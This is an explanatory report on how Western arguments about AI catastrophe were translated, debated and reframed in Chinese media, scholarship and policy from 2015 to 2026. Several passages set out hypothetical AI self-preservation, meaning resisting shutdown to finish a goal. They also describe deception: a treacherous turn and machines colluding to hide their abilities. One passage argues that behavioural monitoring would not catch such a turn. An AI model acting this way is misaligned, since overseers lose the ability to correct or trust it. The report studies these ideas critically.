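# How Western arguments about AI catastrophe have been received and reframed in Chinese media and scholarship

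## What are the Western arguments, and where are they debated in China?

Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists, most of them in Britain and North America, have argued that artificial intelligence could escape human control and, at worst, end humanity. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Chinese scientists began to discuss the idea in print around that time. Since then, Chinese journalists, security scholars, company researchers and officials have translated the argument, adopted parts of it, disputed it and used it for their own purposes. This report covers 2015 to 2026 and focuses on mainland China. Hong Kong and Taiwan have their own media and laws, and the report includes them only where mainland speakers or texts appear there.

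The arguments are called "Western" because they took shape in the West, but the label is a poor guide to who holds them. Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, points to a 2023 paper in which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warned of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Their co-authors included Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, and Xue Lan, an influential adviser on technology policy.

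### The argument, step by step

The first step concerns AI's abilities. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* collects the debate's vocabulary, much of which goes back to Bostrom. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, can handle at least the range of intellectual tasks that a human can. A superintelligence greatly exceeds people in nearly every field. AGI might lead to superintelligence because AI research is itself an intellectual task. A system that was good at it could improve its own design, and the improved version would be better at making further improvements. Bostrom and others call the result an intelligence explosion. The argument doesn't depend on an explosion, because slower progress over decades would also lead to superintelligence, though it would leave more time to prepare.

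According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so greater ability need not bring better goals. The thesis is only about what is possible, and much of the technical dispute is about how often real training would produce a system with bad goals. Designers also find it hard to write down what they want. In one of the glossary's examples, a machine with the goal of making people smile achieves this by paralysing their facial muscles. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that its makers or users intend.

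The next step in the argument is that an AI system might resist being shut down. Some intermediate aims, such as gaining resources or staying switched on, help with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A system that plans well enough could work out that it will not finish its task if someone shuts it down. It would then have a reason to prevent the shutdown, even without malice or fear. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Sceptics reply that this step assumes a machine with long-range goals, and that a very capable system might be more like ordinary software ("tool AI" in the glossary).

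The last step in the argument is that the catastrophe could be permanent. After most technological disasters, the survivors investigate and change the rules, but a superintelligence with a decisive advantage over everyone else could prevent a second attempt. This is why the risk is called existential, a term that covers both human extinction and an outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" what intelligent life could become. For example, people might survive but have no say in their future.

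It is common in China to accept some of these steps and object to others. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter issue from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI might escape control. It gave the danger a medium-to-low priority because it thought such an event unlikely in the near term. The think tank disputed the timing of the first step but did not challenge the logic of the rest.

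Two other kinds of danger, misuse and present harms, are often discussed alongside extinction. In misuse, the AI does what it is asked by someone with harmful aims, such as a fraudster. Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China and a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, distinguishes misuse (滥用, *lanyong*) from accidents (误用, *wuyong*). He would address misuse with law and public scrutiny, and accidents with rigorous testing and supervision from research through to use. Present harms are those people already suffer, such as deepfake fraud or unsafe schedules that an algorithm sets for delivery riders. This group now includes fear of unemployment. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes a sharp rise in that fear over two years, among the public and apparently among senior officials. A Chinese text about "AI risk" may mean any of these dangers, and the word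 *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety and security, makes them easier to confuse.

### Where the debate happens

Party newspapers get the closest reading because the party uses them to show officials and companies what it cares about. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) treats outlets such as *People's Daily*, the paper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, as a source of these signals. The number of times a term appears in them is a rough gauge of the party's interest. In the case of the news app Toutiao, criticism from *People's Daily* came before action by the internet regulator. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of Toutiao's parent company ByteDance, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the app did not need an editor-in-chief. Within weeks *People's Daily* ran an editorial insisting that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief all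 the more. Its website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days in September 2017, and the following April the regulator made app stores block Toutiao downloads for three weeks.

Commercial technology outlets such as Jiqizhixin (机器之心) and QbitAI (量子位) summarise foreign papers, interviews and social media posts for Chinese readers, and what they leave out can matter as much as what they translate. Much of this reaches people through Tencent's messaging app WeChat, where newspapers, firms, professors and private individuals keep "public accounts", a cross between a blog and a newsletter. Engineers and students discuss the same news at length on Zhihu (知乎), a question-and-answer site. All of these outlets and platforms operate under content rules, so the absence of an opinion proves little, but they are better evidence of which ideas reach a wide public.

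State warnings spread on social platforms too. In March 2026 the Ministry of State Security issued guidance titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" on OpenClaw, a program that carries out computer tasks on its own. The phrase passed one million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

Longer arguments appear in academic journals and in reports from think tanks close to the state. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rebecca Arcesati and Rogier Creemers (2024) examined four texts, including a journal article, a white paper and remarks by a vice minister. Creemers noticed a common pattern in which the writer describes the technology, weighs its benefits and dangers, and then advises the authorities on how to guide its spread towards their existing goals. The journal article, by Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong in the *Journal of International Security Studies*, focuses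 on manipulation of public opinion, leaks of government data, military uses, crime, mass unemployment and American dominance. Arcesati and Creemers do not report human extinction among the dangers raised in any of the four texts.

The white paper came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, calls CAICT particularly influential and also singles out Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. University centres also relay foreign work. Liu and Yuan (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, presented the findings of more than 100 experts in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, in the same month the findings were released. The exchange goes both ways, since Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI worked on the *International AI Safety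 Report 2026*.

Standards bodies attract less notice but may matter more, because officials can hold a company to a test more easily than to a principle. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards and the main AI standards, set up a working group on AI safety in 2026. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that joins Tsinghua, CAICT and two state-backed laboratories, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, began work in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that the association still had no staff or budget of its own months later.

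### How an expert's idea becomes a rule

Company executives often dominate arguments over AI policy in the United States, but in China senior academics have the stronger voice. Sheehan says this is because they fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them while developing policy. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen, has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership. Chinese executives are less eager to shape public debate and less able to do so. Zhang Yiming's experience may help explain why, as may Jack Ma's. After Ma, the founder of Alibaba, gave a defiant speech in late 2020, the authorities cancelled the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. Other executives probably drew a lesson from that, though this is hard to prove.

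Companies can also influence regulation more quietly. In a May 2020 report, Tencent's research institute called the word "deepfake" unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. State media had never used the new term, but in January 2022 it appeared in the title of a draft regulation. The regulators also adopted the report's broad definition, so Tencent may have helped bring more of its own business under the rules.

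Sheehan describes the process as a funnel with four layers. First, events create a problem. President Xi Jinping's priorities and the party's ideology then limit how officials may understand it. In the third layer, which Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", scholars, journalists, scientists and lobbyists propose answers. Finally, party and state bodies write the rules. Proposals can move back and forth between layers. Most of the activity behind the early AI regulations took place in the last two layers, and Xi does not appear to have directed the details.

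Outside experts have a say in AI regulation partly because the regulators need them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which led the first wave of AI rules, knows a great deal about controlling online content but much less about the technical and legal side of AI. Sheehan found that it may consult over a hundred experts on a single regulation, and it asks some of them to draft passages. The agency then circulates the draft among its own bureaus and the other ministries, releases it for public comment, and sends it to the ministries again.

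The case of China's delivery riders shows how quickly research can influence regulation through the press. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of two delivery platforms pushed riders to run red lights. Its reporters drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists, who had built on American scholarship. Public anger followed, and in August 2021 a draft regulation on recommendation algorithms included protections for such workers. Advisers who had helped with the drafting told Sheehan that the article had prompted this. Foreign ideas take the same route through the press. Almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited research from the United States.

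However, regulators could see the harm to riders and the harm from deepfakes. A machine that nobody has built has no victims and appears in no viral videos, so the catastrophe argument depends more on the standing of the scientists who make it. They may have influenced the principle that AI should always stay under human control. A science ministry expert committee chaired by Xue Lan included this principle in a September 2021 document, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated it in October 2023. This sequence is consistent with ideas passing from experts to leaders, but it does not establish that the committee's document was the source.

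### How to read a public statement

A Chinese scientist's warning is strong evidence of what the scientist was willing to say in public, weaker evidence of what the scientist believes, and even weaker evidence of what the state will do.

The limits on speech vary by subject, and there is almost no room for debate about Taiwan. Sheehan found the 2023 debate on AI regulation unusually lively and open, because the questions were technical and new and no ministry had old interests to defend. Even so, a proposal that contradicted Xi's expressed wishes would fail. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) puts more emphasis on the limits, arguing that the party's plans for AI as a source of national strength constrain both companies and scientists. Self-censorship, in which an author or editor leaves out sensitive content without a direct order, is nearly invisible from outside, so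 we can infer very little from silence on a subject.

Some foreign observers suspect that Chinese talk of AI safety is insincere and meant for foreign audiences. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three Chinese scientists, offers the best reply. It draws mostly on Chinese-language material from Chinese platforms. Many of the items are speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted in English, so they are very unlikely to have been meant to deceive foreigners. The essay also points out that experts have considerable leeway where the leadership has not settled on a view, so what they choose to raise gives some indication of what they think. Statements that go beyond what official policy required are stronger evidence. For example, Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter that called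 for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4.

The same essay warns that prominent people sometimes repeat a message others have assigned to them. Some may speak up mainly to join an international class of far-sighted technologists, which is more likely when their engagement is recent and shallow. Commercial interest also plays a part. Zhang Bo, for example, is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems. Where the resources go is a useful check. Huang has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, but his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, who makes similar appeals, runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has one of the largest safety programmes in the country.

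Governments need the same scrutiny. At a British summit in 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Sheehan observes that wanting to keep a seat in international rule-making would have been reason enough to sign. In 2025 the new safety network had no website in Chinese, which suggests that its founders had mainly a foreign audience in mind.

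The date of a Chinese expert's statement matters because the official position changes. On 14 September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion of AI danger "fear-mongering", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). A Chinese expert who has dismissed a slowdown since then may well mean it, but risked nothing by saying so, which makes the statement weaker evidence of what the expert believes.

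In 2021 Gao Wen co-wrote a paper arguing that a self-improving AGI would end in catastrophe by default unless people took sufficient countermeasures. In December 2026 he told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hinder it, according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. At the same forum he also supported regulation to make AI systems trustworthy. Gao was already describing AGI as a distant possibility in 2024, well before Guo's remark, and someone who thinks so can fear it in principle and still see no reason to slow down now. His public record can therefore be explained without a change of mind or pressure from above, though it doesn't rule out pressure.

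## How did Chinese scholars first take up the arguments, from 2015 to 2022?

The 2021 paper that Gao Wen co-wrote came late in a discussion that the Chinese press had started by mid-2014. Computer scientists, philosophers and historians of science joined in over the next few years. They disagreed widely, including about whether the subject belonged to science.

### Hawking, a blogger and Bostrom's book

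On 17 June 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said on an American television show that AI might become a real danger in the not too distant future. *机器人“进化”卡在哪？* ("Where Is Robot 'Evolution' Stuck?", *Science and Technology Daily*, 2014) reported the remark eight days later, saying it brought to mind films in which robots rule the world.

CITIC Press published a Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015, but many readers encountered a looser version of the argument. The American blogger Tim Urban posted an essay on the road to superintelligence that January. By February, a translation was spreading on WeChat with a title describing it as the "strongest" case for the singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. Urban compared the creation of a superintelligence to the arrival of an all-powerful god, and said people would then care only about whether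 the god was kind.

William Wang, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, answered in *奇点理论* (2015), a column whose full title is a question about whether "singularity theory" is science or junk science. He complained that Urban's hand-drawn charts had no real data behind them, and he traced the idea to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The complaint doesn't apply to Bostrom's argument, which depends on what a superintelligence would aim at and not on Kurzweil's timetable. But the WeChat essay presented the timetable and the danger together, so readers who saw that the charts were baseless could easily conclude that the danger was too.

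Something similar was happening in English. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) noted that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended the book, and that opinion writers kept trying to refute them by listing what current AI could not do. Bostrom argued that keeping superintelligent systems safe may be hard enough to justify starting work decades early. Musk had given $10 million for research on that problem.

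The fullest early Chinese newspaper account of these arguments appeared in Shanghai's *Wenhui Bao* in April 2015, and a science magazine reprinted it that year for the World Robot Conference. Liu Liyuan (2015), in *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will Intelligent Robots Surpass Humans?"), explained Hawking's reasoning that a machine as clever as a person could redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution holds people back.

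Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who had just co-translated a volume of science fiction from the journal *Nature*, told Liu that people might lose control of AI once it reached the human level and would lose it entirely once AI became superintelligent. He called AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things people were doing. He answered the objection that a copy could never surpass the original by saying that no theorem rules it out and that children are often cleverer than their parents. He also said that if AIs ever meant to rebel, they would agree among themselves never to pass the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation), so as not to alarm anyone. Bostrom has a very similar idea, the "treacherous turn", in which a weak system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop cooperating.

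Liu also interviewed sceptics. Li Jie, who directed a centre for intelligent maintenance at the University of Cincinnati, said that AI could improve only within the field people assigned to it, because software does not think and a person always writes it. General-purpose models have since made that claim hard to defend. Chen Zifu, a doctoral student with a computing background, argued more carefully that much human knowledge comes from having a body and living among other people, and that nobody knows how to write it down as an algorithm. He doubted that machines would match people soon, but he worried that a machine that did absorb human knowledge would form values from it, and that nobody could control which ones.

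### Huang Tiejun's "superbrain"

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, had already gone further than any of them. On 7 January 2015 he published an article in the books newspaper *China Reading Weekly* arguing that humans could build a "superbrain". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* sets out his reasoning. He saw no fundamental barrier to approximating the brain, either in physical devices or in simulation. The resulting machine would have faster and smaller components than neurons and would learn from accumulated data. It could run without rest, cooperate with any number of other machines and repeatedly improve its own design. Because he thought technology was advancing exponentially, Huang expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them, and he expected AGI around 2045.

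Huang drew a mostly hopeful conclusion from the same self-improvement step that leads Bostrom to warn of catastrophe. He thought a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, and that humanity could escape its physical limits by merging into the machine's "even more magnificent" evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that it "remains to be seen" whether angels or devils would arrive.

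The argument is weakest where it infers a superbrain's character from its ability. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a superbrain's breadth of mind would have to come from something other than its intelligence. A machine modelled on the human brain could inherit human ambition as easily as human sympathies. Huang and some of the people who worry about existential risk would also disagree about values, which no technical result would settle. Huang counted a future in which humanity merges into its successor as a success, and they would count it as a loss.

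Huang kept working on "brain-like machines". *类脑机的思想与体系结构综述* (Huang, Yu and Liu, 2019) reviews their design, starting from the theoretical limits of conventional computers. This research matters for the risk argument because someone could copy a brain without understanding it, so a working copy could be as opaque as the original.

### AlphaGo and the question of consciousness

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go four games to one. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie three games to none. Go had been the standard example of a game too subtle for machines, and the two matches did more than any book to get Chinese scholars outside the field of AI to write about it.

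Many of the philosophers among them were unimpressed. *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* (2016) ("How Will 'Strong AI' Change the World?"), an essay in an academic magazine, grants that AlphaGo can "learn" in a metaphorical sense, but classes that as the ability of a tool. Such a program might well pass the Turing test and still have no intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and no qualia (the felt quality of experience). The essay therefore concludes that existing machines can escape control only in the way an aircraft, a dam or a nuclear plant can, though it leaves open that machines built on quantum mechanics might be different. It argues that the real problem is how to stop a small number of people from using the technology to damage everyone else's freedom and dignity by more convenient and better hidden means, which is a pointed thing to print in mainland China.

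A year later *Wenhui Bao* held a round table on the same theme. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had told a Beijing audience that month that inorganic beings would gradually replace organic ones, and an engineer, Liu Dingyi, asked the panel about it. One panellist, Yu Hai, agreed with Harari that machines have intelligence without consciousness, but said his prediction therefore failed, because replacing humanity presupposes a conscious replacement (*Wenhui Bao*, 2017). A machine might learn what people like, Yu said, without understanding why they love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*. He conceded that algorithms could handle most people, whose habits he considered fairly mechanical. He put his trust in the few whose minds follow no algorithm, and in future inventors, who he believed would never let their own creation destroy them.

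Much of the Chinese debate relies on Yu's inference, but it doesn't work against Bostrom. He uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals, and a Go program pursues a win without wanting anything. If a far more capable system pursued a badly specified goal in the same way, its lack of feeling would not make it safe. The inference does work against the danger shown in films, where a machine becomes conscious and turns on its makers, and that was the version most Chinese readers had met. Other scholars on the panel had more practical concerns. The computer scientist Wei Hui said that China was only slightly behind the United States in AI research but still short of original work, according to *Wenhui Bao*'s report from the day before (2017).

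### Should anyone build strong AI?

Computer scientists had their own dispute, over whether to pursue "strong AI" (强人工智能, the usual Chinese term at the time for something like AGI). In January 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning researcher at Nanjing University, published a two-page article on the subject in the bulletin of the China Computer Federation, and Huang replied in the next issue. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and colleagues, 2021), the paper that Huang and Gao co-wrote, summarizes both sides. Zhou held that recent progress had all come from narrow AI and that mainstream researchers were not aiming at AGI. Because of the dangers, he advised against starting work on it. Huang argued that people could not confine themselves to narrow AI, since nothing would stop the evolution of intelligence and consciousness still needed explaining.

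Zhou's advice was stricter than the six-month pause Huang would endorse in 2023, but abstaining from AGI requires little sacrifice if nobody is on the way to building it. The advice gives no guidance to a laboratory that reaches general ability by steadily enlarging a language model. Liu and colleagues, who opposed Zhou, shared his assumption that better algorithms for narrow AI could never add up to AGI. They expected it to come from more precise study of animal and human brains, which they thought might be possible within 20 years. Two other senior figures in their summary, Zhang Bo and the mathematician Xu Zongben, also placed AGI far off. Zhang thought existing methods were flawed, and Xu expected decades of work on what he saw as fundamentally mathematical problems.

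The belief in a gap between today's AI and the dangerous kind persisted after ChatGPT's release. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, Yang Qingfeng (2025), a philosopher at Fudan University, rejects the idea that AI will progress smoothly from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. Yang compares the path to a cracked rock that hasn't fully split. One crack is the point where AI changes from a tool into an agent. Unlike Zhou's claim, Yang's is about what changes as AI develops, and a single line of engineering could produce all of those changes.

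### Zhao Tingyang's near worries and distant danger

Zhao Tingyang, a well-known philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published a long essay in 2018 that treats superintelligence as an existential risk. Jeffrey Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* introduced the essay to English readers the same year. Ding was then at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed.

Zhao separates the distant danger from four near-term worries, none of which requires a machine that outthinks humanity. One is a paradox about self-driving cars, which he distinguishes from the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several). Another is unemployment, where he argues that Marx failed to foresee high technology. He also fears AI weapons and people becoming estranged from one another.

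Zhao explains his fear of superintelligence more clearly in an article from the following January. In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, Zhao (2019) writes that the danger will come from self-consciousness "rather than its capacity". He uses the word differently from Yu Hai, whose position sounds similar. Zhao means a machine's ability to reflect on its own system and so work out how to remake it with new rules, and he has in mind especially a machine that can invent a language as powerful as human natural language. Whether the machine feels anything hardly matters to this definition. Such a machine is close to Bostrom's self-improving one, and a laboratory could in principle test for this kind of self-consciousness.

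Zhao's essay sets out three conditions for safety.

Zhao wants boundless energy, from sources such as extremely efficient solar power, so that people and a superintelligence have no need to compete. This answers the part of the instrumental convergence argument about resources. It assumes that the two sides would fight over energy and that the machine would need only a limited amount. A system with an open-ended goal could use any amount, and it would also seek land, materials and protection from being switched off. Plentiful energy would also remove a constraint on the machine. The proposal makes most sense for an AI with modest aims, which is the least worrying kind.

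A built-in self-destruct would set off a kind of bomb inside any system that tried to modify its own programming. It is aimed at the threat in Zhao's 2019 article, a machine that rewrites its own rules. The design assumes that the device can distinguish forbidden changes from ordinary learning, which is a problem because a learning system changes itself all the time. It also assumes that a superintelligence could not disable the device or copy itself elsewhere. A deeper problem is that, in Bostrom's account, a system has reason to protect its present goals from change, so a machine that started with a bad goal might never modify the part of its program that holds it, and so never set off the bomb.

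*Tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven", is an old Chinese term for the whole world as one political community. Zhao had spent years developing it into a theory in which politics starts from the world and not from competing states. In the essay, he proposes a tianxia order as the political answer to AI, because no device inside a machine can stop rival states from building whatever gives them an advantage. The self-destruct device also depends on this order, since one country that left it out would undo the precaution for everyone. But no such order exists, and the proposal assumes that great powers would give up much of their rivalry before superintelligence arrives. Even a united world would still have to solve the technical problem.

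Of the three, tianxia draws least on Western writing on AI. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence built only for the benefit of all humanity, and Brundage criticised him for saying little about how rival projects would come to cooperate. Zhao at least saw that such cooperation needed a theory of politics, though his theory is more demanding than the problem it is supposed to solve. He returned to the subject in a short book in 2022, which Zhou Xuejian reviewed in English in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*. Whatever its prospects, tianxia is a counterexample to a vague view Zhou Xuejian mentions, that Chinese philosophy might struggle with the questions AI raises.

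### Humanists, Marxists and "knowledge that leads to ruin"

Some scholars accepted that AI could be catastrophic but objected to the pessimism. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), the Peking University philosopher Han Shuifa (2019) allowed that a superintelligence could dominate, enslave or even destroy humanity. But he thought popular opinion contradicted itself, because it denied that human nature had to change and then despaired over what AI might become. He argued that people improve their own intellect as they invent AI, and that gene editing lets them begin to direct their own evolution. His optimism depends on human improvement keeping pace with AI. Bostrom considered human enhancement and thought machines would have enormous advantages, since people can copy and edit software and add to its memory, while a human generation takes decades.

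Yuan Wei makes a Marxist version of the objection in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("Will AI rule humanity or serve it?", 2021). Yuan argues that AI's benefits and risks both come from how it is used rather than from the technology itself, and that its use is ultimately determined by the mode of production, meaning how a society organises ownership and work. This explains well why an algorithm might push delivery riders to run red lights. It is much weaker on loss of control, because a system that its owners cannot restrain would be dangerous whoever owned it. The argument also has an obvious appeal in a socialist state, where readers may conclude that the worst risks belong to capitalism.

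The most alarmed writers of the period were historians and philosophers of science, who do not seem to have started from Bostrom's work. In August 2020 the *Journal of Engineering Studies* ran several articles on catastrophic risks from technology in general, which shared the keyword 致毁知识 (*zhihui zhishi*), roughly "knowledge that leads to ruin". Liu Yidong (2020), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* that all of humanity's lines of defence against such risks had serious holes. Liu blamed trade wars, technology wars and arms races, among other things, and called for a shift from competition to cooperation. Liu Xiaoting (2020), in *风险本质与发展转型*, saw the risks as signs of a fatal flaw in development itself and a general crisis of civilisation.

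Wang Yanyu, a colleague of Liu Yidong's, applied the approach to AI in *人工智能风险研究* (2020). He named strong AI as the major future risk and doubted that existing governance could contain it. In his view, ethical codes would not bind anyone, companies would not police themselves, terrorists might obtain the technology, and scientists recognised no forbidden areas of research. He wanted a new academic field devoted to the problem. In these articles, the danger comes from how societies produce knowledge, and a machine's goals are only one instance of it. Western work on existential risk has a similar strand, but in China it developed within the history of science, away from the laboratories where people were building AI.

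### The 2021 paper on AGI risk

Liu Yuqing and colleagues brought the argument into engineering with their paper in *Strategic Study of CAE*, the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The paper came out of an academy project on the "safety/security" and "self-reliant, controllable" development of new AI. They wrote that Chinese researchers and companies had concentrated on developing AI and paid little attention to making AGI safe.

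They find three sources of risk. The first is that nobody can interpret the models. If a brain-like machine diagnoses a patient, doctors can estimate its reliability from statistics but cannot learn which facts about the patient led to the diagnosis. The second is unreliable algorithms and hardware. For example, a European rocket failed because a number was too large for its hardware, and faulty assumptions in trading software contributed to a sudden crash on Wall Street. The third is "autonomous consciousness". An AGI that could set the rules of its own evolution might improve itself repeatedly until it was far beyond human understanding. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* matches the three to a scheme Western researchers already used, which divides safety into assurance (being able to check a system), robustness (keeping it reliable) and specification (giving it the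 right goal).

Liu and colleagues assess the risk by looking at an AGI's capability, motives and behaviour. For capability, they use an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which tasks form a landscape and the water rises as computers master them. The critical point comes when computers can design AI themselves. On motives, they warn of the treacherous turn. On behaviour, they conclude that tests early in development may reveal little about how an AGI will act later, because it can devise its own strategies.

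The debt to *Superintelligence* is heavy. Liu and colleagues cite it five times, in the English edition. Their four ways of choosing an AI's motives come straight from Bostrom:

- specifying rules or goals directly
- "domesticating" the system so that its ambitions stay small
- starting from a mind that already has good motives and enhancing it
- letting the AI work out its own standards by a procedure that people lay down

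Even the Chinese paper's most quoted sentence, that an intelligence explosion would by default end in certain disaster, closely follows the opening of Bostrom's chapter on control. So does the hope that people could set the starting conditions to make the outcome at least acceptable. But Bostrom treated the disaster as something to suspect and prepare for, while the Chinese paper calls it "inevitable".

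The countermeasures are less derivative. Liu and colleagues propose standardising model components, training methods, datasets and safety requirements, and setting explicit rules for each action a system can take. They would also adapt "trusted computing", a defence against malicious code that works like an immune system, to monitor an AGI's behaviour and interrupt it when it departs from the right values. They call for international cooperation and more home-grown specialists. These are the proposals of engineers advising a state, and many would be useful even for AI far short of superintelligence.

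*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls the paper "rather meandering" and points to its use of "consciousness". One section treats autonomous consciousness as a main source of danger, while another recommends that researchers pursue meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, partly so that AGI can develop consciousness as humans do. The essay also objects to the passage on giving AGI human values, which calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible route, then says reinforcement learning helps values accumulate, then says only a full simulation of a human brain will work. The passage is probably inconsistent because it condenses Bostrom's chapter on acquiring values into two paragraphs. Bostrom considers evolution, reinforcement learning, the gradual build-up of values and brain emulation as separate candidates with separate faults, but in the paper they read like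 a single plan. The paper cites Huang's hopeful 2015 article for brain simulation, so six years later the superbrain had become a possible way of keeping AGI safe.

Liu and colleagues are also inconsistent in a way that matters more in practice. They warn that good behaviour in early tests proves little, yet they rely on monitoring behaviour to catch an AGI whose values are wrong. Monitoring would detect nothing to interrupt before the AGI made its treacherous turn.

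Sheehan also found the paper's arguments familiar and thought it notable mainly because of Gao's influence among scientists and politicians. That is fair, but Gao is the last of seven authors and Huang the second to last, the usual places for senior researchers, so the paper is better evidence of what Gao was willing to put his name to than of what he wrote or thought himself. Gao did later lecture on the subject, and the science ministry committee's principle of human control came a few months after the paper.

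### Zhang Bo: control already lost

In a speech at the Wuzhen internet conference in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Zhang Bo said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines' intelligence approached or surpassed their own. "Unexpectedly, we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary," he said.

He was talking about neural networks, and the remark is part of his long-standing account of AI's history. In the first generation, programmers wrote knowledge as rules, which made the systems rigid and limited. The second generation learns from data and is far more capable, but it is fragile and hard to explain or control. Zhang wants a third generation that fixes these faults by combining knowledge and data with algorithms and computing power. His worries in 2022 were therefore about immediate problems, namely biased algorithms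 and deepfake fraud, and he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons.

Zhang's usage stretches the term, since an engineer who can't predict what a network will do with an odd input can still switch it off, whereas in Bostrom's scenario nobody can. Someone who heard only the slogan might think Zhang was announcing the catastrophe. The two meanings are still connected, because developers who cannot guarantee the behaviour of a simple system have little reason to expect better from a powerful one built in the same way. Anyone can check Zhang's version today, and it gives regulators something to act on, which a warning about superintelligence mostly does not.

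Zhang doesn't think better engineering will remove the problem entirely. He has said that machines cannot become intelligent while completely obeying human "control", because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". The philosophers had disagreed about consciousness, but *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that Zhang probably means long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan. If so, he and Bostrom are worried about much the same kind of AI, and critics who reply that computers have no feelings have misunderstood them both.

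## What changes when the key terms are put into Chinese?

Zhang Bo's remark about lost control would be ambiguous in any language. Other confusions arise only in translation between Chinese and English, and they affect how much worry about catastrophe a foreign reader finds in China.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for what English-speaking engineers divide into safety and security. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao Xingyu (2026), of Wuhan University's cybersecurity school, borrows a test for telling the two apart. Safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that comes to the system from outside. A self-driving car whose vision software misreads a junction has a safety problem, while a car that someone can hack has a security problem.

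Zhao Xingyu gives an example of how using *anquan* for both safety and security could mislead reviewers. A carmaker argues that its vehicle has a safeguard against every hazard it has identified. An attacker could defeat that argument by installing a fake software update that changes how the car perceives its surroundings. If the documents call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may recheck the list of hazards and never ask how the car verifies its updates. Some English research terms also become almost unreadable in Chinese. "Security-informed safety", for example, becomes roughly "*anquan*-informed *anquan*".

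In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to stress national security and crime, but the old and new names are identical when translated literally into Chinese.

Zhao Xingyu proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保), a word associated with guarding people and buildings, for security. This would help engineers but would do little for readers looking for concern about catastrophe, because the narrower *anquan* would still cover everything from a faulty brake to human extinction. People who separate safety from security also disagree about where the line falls. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counts the use of AI to develop biological weapons as a safety topic, while Zhao puts resistance to misuse under security.

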